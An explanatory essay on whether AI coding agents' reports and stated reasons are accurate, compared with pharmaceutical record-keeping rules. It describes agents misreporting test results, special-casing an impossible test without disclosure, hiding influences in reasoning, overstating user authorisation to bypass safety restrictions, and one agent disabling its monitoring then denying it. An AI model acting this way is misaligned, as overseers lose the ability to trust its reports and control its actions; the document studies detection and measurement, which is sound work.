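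Agreement between an agent's records is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because the agent often writes one record from another. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added four files to a list of six pending tasks, reported that 14 were now pending, and put the same wrong total in the project's status file. Only when the user asked how six had become 14 did the agent count the files and find ten. The count was independent evidence of the total, but the status file wasn't, just as a weight worked out from a test result can't independently confirm that result.

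Accurate commit messages can produce a false description when combined. Suppose the clinic's agent first commits code that stores every time in a single standard zone, then later commits a reversal along with a fix applied when times are displayed. Each message truthfully describes its own commit. But if the agent assembles the pull request description from the messages, it may say that times are stored in a single zone, which is no longer true of the final code. Pham and Ghaleb found signs that agents work this way. The length of the commit messages was the best predictor of how well a description matched them, which the researchers took to mean that agents relied more on individual commits than on the change as a whole. They advise developers to have agents reason over the full set of changes.

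A fixed format would help. If every description has the same fields for what changed, which tests ran, which version they ran on, and what remains unchecked, readers can easily spot an empty field, and software can compare the others with the log.

### Claims that the tests passed

The diff can't show whether a test ran, so a reader who has only the diff has to take the agent's word for it. Of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 21 misreported the outcome of a check. One agent ran a code checker called Biome and kept only one line of its output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." That line shows only that the check ran and changed nothing. It can appear even when there are errors, and a later check found an error.

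More often, agents did a real check but overstated what it showed. In 56 cases they treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. For example, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it tested one drum and certified the whole shipment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the stand-alone test succeeded and that startup in the real program was still unchecked.

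In 71 other cases, the code failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle, and in 110 the agent claimed to have finished something that was still missing a part. Many of these reports came with passing tests, so checking the test results wouldn't have shown that the reports were wrong.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes, drawn from 20,574 real sessions, in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. About 23% involved an agent misreporting its own work. The overall rate of these episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that involved misreporting rose. Some of that rise may come from a shift toward command-line tools, where misreporting made up 27% of episodes, compared with 20% in code editors. The rise wasn't statistically significant within either command-line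 tools or code editors alone.

Agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the episodes that visibly ended in a resolution. That figure covers every kind of failure. The researchers counted an episode only if a developer had objected, so the figure understates self-correction and leaves out false reports that nobody noticed.

An agent can also mislead by saying nothing. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude models programming tasks in which one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. In 55 runs, a model passed by writing a special case for that test. The runs ended as soon as the submission passed, and none called for a report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 accounted for 52 of these runs and didn't mention the special case in any of them, mostly because they wrote no visible text. Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the model had changed,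 why, and anything the user should know. The models disclosed the special case in all 55 reports.

"All tests pass" would have been literally true in each of those runs. A team that asks only for a commit message may never learn about the special case, but could probably find out by adding Ghosh's question to the agent's instructions. The tasks were small and the cheating was crude, so agents may not admit to cheating as fully on longer jobs.

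### What developers report about their own models

Before releasing a model, companies now test whether it accurately describes what it did. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's guide to an Anthropic system card (the safety report released with a new model), reports one such test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of coding sessions 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

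Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the model was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. However, it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. In its own use of the model, Anthropic also found rare cases in which it worked around safety restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Cases of this general kind occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. They matter for change records because "the user approved this" is a claim about an event, which can be checked against the user's message in the log.

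ABC News reported in October 2026 that one OpenAI agent had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

A low rate in a company's tests may not carry over to ordinary use if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure from the system card for Mythos 5.2: in 43% of the model's behavioural audit transcripts, Anthropic's inspection of its internal state linked a belief that it was being tested to a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. The trend in the published rates is still encouraging, but a team should sample its own agents' reports before relying on them.

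### Checking claims against the log automatically

Fixed rules can test the simplest claims. If an agent writes that the tests pass, its log should contain a test command that ran after the last edit and finished without errors. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* uses such rules to count runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, or ran a destructive command without mentioning it.

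A rule that checks only an agent's actions can wrongly label an honest report as false. In a pilot with a small model, Ghosh used the record of actions to label nine runs as false claims of success, because the model had edited a test and then declared the job done. All nine reports had openly mentioned the edit, so a checker has to read the report as well as the record of actions.

*CodeFuse-CommitEval*, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether language models could tell if a commit message matched its diff. On average, the models caught 86% of the inconsistent messages, and 80% of the messages they flagged were inconsistent. Performance varied a lot with the type of error. A wrong file name should be easy to catch by checking the list of changed files, while catching a wrong account of what the code does requires understanding the code.

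Models created the benchmark's inconsistent messages by altering good ones, and inconsistent messages may be far rarer in real projects. The simple estimate for the older agents was 24 misaligned descriptions per 1,000. At that rate, a checker that catches 86% of misaligned descriptions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise about 21 true alarms and 49 false ones per 1,000 descriptions. With seven in ten alarms false, reviewers would soon stop reading them.

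Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which checks each claim in a report against the record of the session. It uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier cases. On 2,356 claims from real reports, 90.9% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 87.0% of the bad claims. With a one-line request to find such claims, the same model scored 78.8% and 59.7%. FaithDetector's published rates imply that it raised about 460 alarms, about 40 of them false, and missed about 60 bad claims.

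These results come from a natural sample of reports, so the high precision is less likely to fall sharply in practice than the benchmark figure. But one in five claims was bad, and if an agent made fewer errors, a larger share of the checker's alarms would be false. The people who labelled the claims may also have made some of the same mistakes as the checker, and nobody has tested the checker on companies' private code.

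In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scroll, which loads more entries as the reader moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the difference and the one-line request didn't. In another report, the agent said an installation command had created a particular file. The command normally creates that file, the file had been absent beforehand, and the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. A drug inspector might agree with the flag, since records should show what happened, not what normally happens. For most software, the annotators' more lenient view seems right.

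A team could run a checker before the agent delivers its report and send any alarms back to the agent for correction. One agent in the sessions reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only added the code that makes a tooltip available. A good correction would keep the other six and say that the seventh is missing. An agent that has learned only to avoid alarms might instead withdraw the whole claim or write descriptions too vague to check. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any scoring system on three versions of the same report, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges everything, to make sure the accurate one scores highest.

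## Accurate about the reason: whether the stated reason is the real one

An inspector who doubts the 9.8 mg in a notebook can check the balance's printout, but no printout records why the analyst weighed the sample twice. Even if the analyst writes the reason down promptly and signs and dates it correctly, the inspector has only the analyst's word for it. The same is true of the clinic agent's stated reason, "to keep the fix small", because the session log records what the agent wrote and did but not its motive.

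Some reasons include a testable claim. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) proposes that an experimental coding agent should commit a change only after tying it to a hypothesis it formed in advance, and that recorded measurements should come from running the code, never from the agent's description. If the clinic's agent predicts that its fix will handle both clock changes without touching the database, a test can show whether that is right. A wrong prediction counts against the reason, while a correct one shows that the reason was good, though the agent may still have chosen the fix for a different reason.

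### When a sound justification is enough

A GMP reviewer mostly asks whether a justification is scientifically sound and supported by evidence. Suppose an analyst shortens a chromatography run from 30 minutes to 20 and writes that every peak appears by minute 15. The laboratory also needs the data that section 211.194(b) requires for a modified method. If the data support the change, the shorter run is acceptable even if the analyst mainly wanted to go home earlier. Similarly, a code reviewer who has read the diff, run fresh tests and agreed that correcting the times at display is sensible can approve the change without knowing why the agent made it.

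Checking stated reasons one at a time can miss bias across a series of decisions. Suppose one laboratory test in ten has a small fault that would justify discarding the result, whether the sample passed or failed. An analyst who looks for faults only after a failure can write a true and sound justification every time, and the reported results will still be biased towards passing. A reviewer who reads the justifications one by one will find nothing wrong. An agent creates the same bias if it calls a test unreliable only when the test fails.

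The real reason also matters to anyone who has to predict the agent's next change. The clinic's diff fits several reasons for correcting the times at display. If the clinic then asks for text message reminders, an agent that was avoiding the database will probably add another correction in the reminder code, leaving conversions scattered through the program. An agent that only wanted a small fix may change the database this time, if that takes fewer lines.

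When something goes wrong, a false reason leads people to investigate the wrong cause. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system mistakes a cyclist for a static sign while its written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the text will debug the wrong failure.

Checking whether a stated reason is sound helps least when the agent has a hidden aim. An agent that wants less oversight could turn off a logging setting and explain that the log had grown too large to read. The explanation might be true, and a reviewer who judged it on its merits would approve the change.

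### Planting a hint

Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four requirements. Each stated step has to matter to the answer, the answer has to depend on the stated reasoning, the account has to include every critical factor, and the reasoning has to be correct by the standards of its field. A GMP review tests correctness fairly well but barely tests the other three. Barez and colleagues hold correctness least strictly, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

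Nobody can observe the real cause of a model's answer directly, so researchers introduce a known one. Suppose they ask a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option C. The model switches its answer to C on 30 questions, and 12 of those 30 reasoning traces mention the professor, so it scores 40%. The other 70 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the answer.

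*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an experiment on whether models disclose what influenced their answers. Anthropic planted six types of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a fragment of grading code that gave the answer away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. In a related experiment, models learned to exploit such hints through trial-and-error training, and they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. Coding agents may have the same problem, because developers often train them by rewarding them for passing tests.

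Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the developer's training method predicted this rate better than the model's size did. Models acknowledged the hint least often when it was an answer they had apparently given earlier (35.5%), followed by when it was a user's opinion (53.9%). Similar situations arise in software work, where an agent often returns to its own earlier code or is told which fix the developer prefers.

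The most useful result for readers of commit messages is a keyword count, in which about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as models recognising the hint's influence and suppressing it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most things. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that coding agents' reports referred to only about one action in eleven. On either explanation, a team that keeps only the final message will often lose the record of what really influenced the change, even when the agent wrote it down in its trace.

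These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The reasoning traces of the main commercial models are also hidden, so outsiders can run this test properly only on models whose reasoning is public.

### Influences that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. A coding agent gets much of its information from files, issue trackers and command output, and it may report those influences differently. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources in 15 open-weight models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

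The researchers gave each model a contested question, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. The same text appeared in the user's message in some runs and in a tool's output in others. The researchers then checked whether the answer followed the user's views and whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it. A passing mention of the user's politics did not count as such a decision.

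All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the two routes ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Answers followed the preference between 43% and 58% of the time in every condition, so the models weren't simply ignoring the tools' output.

To narrow the gap, Gema and colleagues instructed models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. The gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, the narrowing was not an improvement, because it came largely from the models becoming less open about what the user had told them directly.

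The study concerned political preferences rather than clock changes, and the researchers wrote the tool call into the conversation themselves. Still, the result suggests that if the clinic's agent read in a project file that the lead developer dislikes database changes, that preference could shape the fix without appearing in the trace. The session log would at least show that the agent had opened the file.

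### Rationalising without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false reasons in models' answers to ordinary questions with nothing planted in them. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the same question with the films swapped. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

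Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked 200 times whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 198 times, typically explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, this time on the grounds that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. Each explanation seems reasonable alone, but they apply different standards, and neither mentions the apparent cause of the answers, a bias towards no.

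The researchers flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a modest reasoning budget, had 0.04%, or two pairs in the whole set.

The same Claude model left out the hint in three quarters of the cases in Anthropic's test but almost never rationalised in this one. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had already changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the great majority on which the model had no strong leaning to hide. Neither figure is the chance that a given commit message states a false reason. That depends on how often something unmentioned drives an agent's choices, which neither study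 measured for code.

Some of the flagged pairs may also be innocent, because a differently worded question may lead a model to recall different facts and reason honestly from them. In about half of the flagged pairs, the model's facts changed between the two questions and its style of argument did not. But in a median of 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is better for finding answers to distrust than for certifying answers as correct. A reviewer can likewise treat a bad reason in a rationale as a warning and a good one as weak evidence.

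### What a model can report about itself

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, including a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits in columns and carrying the one.

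The model had probably learned that explanation from the many texts that teach addition. Something similar could happen with software. Books and code reviews often advise keeping fixes small, so a model is likely to write "to keep the fix small" whether or not size affected its choice.

Researchers are still studying whether models can observe and report their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a strict definition, under which a model has to register its internal state before describing it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies that definition. A report has to be accurate, and it has to change if the internal state changes. The state also has to influence the report within the model, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify. An agent that infers the purpose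 of a change by rereading its diff doesn't qualify either, even when it infers correctly.

That study altered a model's internal state without changing the visible text, and found evidence that the alteration caused the model's report. Other experiments have been less encouraging. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gave a model an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer and could train the model to name it. But when they simply asked, the model reported the state no more often than in comparison runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

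*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews the experiment closest to change rationales, by Plunkett and colleagues. They trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for several attributes, then asked in a fresh session how heavily the models weighed each one. The reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other, accounting for 25% to 30% of the variation. Models without the training did no better than chance, so the reports contained real information. However, the models may have learned a fact about their preferences in training and later recalled it, as someone might recall being told that they are impatient. In the paper's own tests, a simple statistical tool given only the input did as well as the model.

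An agent's answer to "why did you do that?" is probably better than a guess in some circumstances, but nobody has shown that it is as reliable as an instrument reading.

### Whether the trace is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning can't by itself explain a model's answer, because a model computes along many paths at once and text can follow only one line of argument. They describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working and the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144. The deleted step looked essential, but the model had another way to reach the answer. Of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used written reasoning, 217 relied on it as a true account of the model's computation.

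Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests wrongly count an incomplete account as a false one. In some models, more than half of the traces that a hint test marked unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more room to write raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning did not mention it.

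The strongest evidence in favour of traces is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. Earlier clues had been so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down, so METR added clues that took more work. One was a commit message that gave the expected answer as the length of a line of Latin filler text plus 4,002, so the model had to count 54 characters and add. In 21,272 runs with clues that models couldn't use without writing out steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the steps and the clue.

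METR got this result with a relaxed standard. A trace passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. A model that gave a false source for the numbers but showed the calculation would pass. That is reasonable for catching misbehaviour, and METR's automatic detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue. The standard guarantees less for a change rationale, because an agent could copy a fix from a colleague's abandoned branch, explain clearly how it works, and never give the source. METR also prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them more open about it.

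The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues want people to keep using traces for communication and monitoring, and METR warns against taking them at face value. For a software team, the main question is how much reasoning the decision required. If the clinic's agent had to read through several functions to discover that an older part of the program expects local times, it probably wrote those steps down, and the trace is good evidence that they shaped the fix. If it just preferred a familiar pattern, it had no need to write out any steps, and the stated reason could have been composed after the choice was made.

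### People invent reasons too

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. In one, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Language models have made the same mistake. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers rearranged the options in sample questions so that the correct one was always in the same place. Models then tended to pick the option in that place, and their explanations never mentioned its position.

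In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they had never made, occasionally praising features that only the rejected face had. This effect became known as choice blindness.

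A team could try the same trick on an agent by taking the finished session, replacing the display fix with the single-zone fix the agent had abandoned, and asking why the agent chose it. If the agent defends the swapped version as fluently as the real one, its explanations after the event are weak evidence of why it made its decisions. The test suits messages written in a new session, because an agent that can still see its trace may notice the switch.

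Drug regulators expect analysts to support their reasons for a change, so it is fair to ask the same of an agent. PIC/S expects evidence for the reason behind a critical correction, and the FDA expects data behind a changed method.

There are two reasons to ask more of an agent than of an analyst. First, an analyst who gives a principle as a reason will usually remember it, so colleagues can hold the analyst to it next week, whereas an agent starting a new session has no memory of its reason unless someone supplies it. Second, one model may write most of a project's rationales. However, agents are much easier to test, because a team can re-run their work with one thing changed.

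### Removing the cited factor

The most direct test of a stated reason is to remove the factor it cites and repeat the task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test for language models in *Would this change your answer?*. In a programming example, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script whose randomNum function took two inputs named max and min. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b and left the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it.

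An investigation like this took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2 with a leading model. That is too expensive for every commit in a busy project but affordable for a sample of commits or for a change that caused an incident.

For the clinic, the team might suspect that the real reason was the instruction to leave the database alone. It could test this by running the task 20 times with that instruction and 20 times without it. If the agent corrected the times at display in 19 of the runs with the instruction and 3 of the runs without it, the instruction clearly mattered, and "to keep the fix small" is at best part of the reason. A drop from 19 to 15 could easily be chance.

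The test can also miss a real cause. If the instruction and the older part of the program would each have been enough to rule out a database change, removing either one alone leaves the agent's choice the same. The team would wrongly conclude that neither mattered unless it also removed both together. Edits can also have side effects, since shortening a prompt may change how the agent reads the rest. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out experiments that changed several things at once. They also excluded unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording, because such changes had no coherent cause.

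Some stated reasons can't be tested by deleting something. "To keep the fix small", for example, refers to a preference inside the model. The team can test it indirectly by preparing a copy of the program in which the database fix takes fewer lines than the display fix. If the agent cares about size, it should switch to the database fix. A hidden aim is even harder to test, because the team has to suspect it before they can design a run without it.

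Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The investigator did no better than one with only the transcript. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them as cause and effect.

### Predicting a new case

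A true reason should also help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question. It does this with and without the first model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

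score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. An explanation that allows perfect prediction scores 100%, and one that misleads the predictor scores below zero.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and income, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations helped for every model. A model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly, which limits the score. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible score was about 78%, and it got 36%.

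Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, which the averages don't show. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

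Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanation is better than another model's. When they replaced it with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the model family. That suggests a model's own explanation contains a little information about the model that isn't visible from outside. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained pairs of models to predict their own and each other's behaviour. In their experiment the outside model had learned from many examples, while in Mayne's it had seen one question and one answer, so an outside model may be able to close the gap with enough examples. If so, a team with hundreds of its agent's past changes might predict the next one about as well from those as from the agent's reasons.

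*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that good results on a prediction test don't always show that the explanation was informative, because the predicting model can bypass it and work out the answer itself. Comparing accuracy with and without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, reduces this problem. But their questions had two possible answers, whereas an agent fixing the clinic's program could write thousands of different diffs, and scoring predictions of free-form text is still an open problem. A team can avoid this by asking a narrow question with a checkable answer. For example, it could give a reviewer the agent's rationale and a new request for text-message reminders, ask whether the agent will change the database, and then run the agent to find out.

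## Legible: what a human reviewer can read, and what a signature shows

For an ordinary change, few teams will re-run a task with one factor removed. Usually a reviewer reads the rationale, decides that it makes sense and approves it. GMP requires readable records, but regulators first wrote that requirement with handwriting in mind.

### Readable, permanent and of use

On paper, legibility includes permanence. Anyone can rub out a pencil entry, and the thermal paper in some balance printers fades. The draft revision of the European GMP chapter on documentation, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, calls for clear, legible and indelible entries on media that last for the whole retention period. It defines legible information as "readable and unambiguous in order to be understandable and of use". By that definition, a neatly typed column of weights without units is not legible. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’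 Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* applies the same expectation to images, video and sound.

A firm must be able to produce its electronic records in a form a person can read. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), on computerised systems, requires that firms be able to print clear copies of stored data and convert audit trails to a "generally intelligible form". The draft PIC/S *Annex 11* meant to replace it also expects reviewers to be able to search and sort the trail, and rules out handing over a locked, flat file.

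An agent's session log easily meets the 2011 wording because it is plain text. But the 5-megabyte log used earlier to estimate storage costs would contain roughly 800,000 words, which would take a person about 58 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Much of it is command output that a reviewer can skip, but only with a search tool and some idea of what to look for.

### Fluent text that a reviewer can't use

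Length often makes an agent's rationale hard to review, even though the individual sentences are usually clear. The reasoning behind the coin puzzle mentioned earlier came to 2,588 tokens, which takes about eight minutes to read. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than five hours. Most reviewers will read a summary instead, and will then depend on whoever wrote it.

Unfamiliar terms can also stop a reviewer from checking a rationale. Suppose the clinic's agent writes "Defers normalisation to the view layer to avoid the DST fold in the legacy slot index." A programmer who works with clocks will recognise the "fold" as the hour that occurs twice when the clocks go back. The clinic's manager may understand all the other words and still not know whether the sentence is true. The agent may also have made up the name "legacy slot index" during the session, and then the programmer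 can't judge the sentence either. "Corrects the times on screen, because the old appointment list expects local time" would give both of them something to check.

Reasoning traces can also become unreadable in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero, a model trained purely by rewarding correct results, mixed languages and was hard to read. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that all of them except Claude produced stretches that neither people nor AI monitors could follow. Those models returned to normal prose for their final answers, so someone reading only the answer would not have seen the problem.

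Jose also tested whether the garbled parts mattered. Accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that it was using the garbled parts too. But when Jose sampled many answers to the same question, the less legible traces were no more or less accurate, so the role of the garbled parts remains unclear. Legibility was worse on harder questions, where a reviewer most needs the trace.

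Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found more reassuring results in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model score traces on legibility (whether a person could follow them) and coverage (whether they included everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored highly on both. The choice of models and questions probably explains some of the difference from Jose's result, and a model can have a high average score even if a few of its traces are unreadable.

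Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. A provider's summary can't show whether the original reasoning was readable, because the summary is fluent either way.

### The Purolea letter

Readable documents are of little use if nobody competent reads them. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, told FDA investigators in October 2025 that it had used AI agents to help comply with the agency's rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the templates for making each batch. According to the FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and met GMP.

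The FDA cited section 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, the studies that show a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. The firm replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because the AI agent never told it. Reading the agent's documents carefully might not have helped, since the fault was an omission. To notice such a gap, a reviewer has to know from another source what should be there.

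Besides the firm's problems with AI, the investigator saw insects and filth, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes.

The FDA's warning letter to Purolea concerned procedures and specifications, not change rationales, and addressed only that firm's violations. The FDA made no finding about whether a machine's stated reasons were true. If Purolea had an agent write the justification for a change to a procedure, the demand for clearance would presumably cover that text too. The person clearing it could judge whether the justification was sound, but not whether it was the agent's real reason.

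### The European drafts

European regulators have gone further towards writing rules for AI. From July to October 2025, they consulted on revisions to Chapter 4 and Annex 11 and on a new annex on AI, *Annex 22*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group drafted the texts with PIC/S, received about 1,300 comments on Annex 22 alone.

Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many commenters objected to a blanket exclusion of large language models. EMA responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its page announcing the workshop, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions for the experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

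The AI annex and Chapter 4 were both still unfinished in late November. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date for the AI annex. The Annex 11 drafters had about 2,900 comments to work through in April. All the wording below could therefore change.

Draft Annex 22 covers models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models normally fail the second condition, and the draft says firms should not use them in critical GMP applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Firms may use them elsewhere if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. The draft doesn't mention agents or the justifications they write for software changes, but it would probably rule out using an agent to justify a change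 to the software that decides whether a batch passes, because the agent's text would become part of a GMP record.

**Features behind a decision.** Under section 8, a firm testing a model for critical use should record which features of the test data contributed to each classification or decision, and should review whether they are relevant. The draft suggests techniques such as SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a camera system scores tablets for rejection. A normal tablet scores 0.10, a cracked one 0.60, a discoloured one 0.20, and one with both faults 0.80. SHAP credits each fault with its average effect over every order of adding them:

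- crack: the average of 0.60 − 0.10 and 0.80 − 0.20, which is 0.55
- colour: the average of 0.20 − 0.10 and 0.80 − 0.60, which is 0.15

The two add up to 0.70, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. If most of the credit had gone to a shadow on the conveyor belt, the reviewer would know that the system was rejecting the right tablets for the wrong reason.

These figures come from running the model on altered inputs, not from asking it to explain itself. Drapeau (2026) points out in a trade-press column, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, that asking a language model for its reasons only produces more output. SHAP is hard to apply to the clinic's agent because a diff isn't a single score and the inputs run to thousands of words. The nearest practical equivalent is to remove one instruction and repeat the task. Section 8 applies only to testing, so even a compliant system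 need not record the features behind each decision in daily use.

Sections 3.3 and 10.5 cover models whose output informs a person's decision. If the firm has tested the model less thoroughly because a person will check it, the description of the model's intended use should include that person's responsibility. The firm should then monitor the reviewer's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the reviewer may have to check every output. Few software teams could meet this standard today, since they may know how often their tests fail but not how often their reviewers miss a fault.

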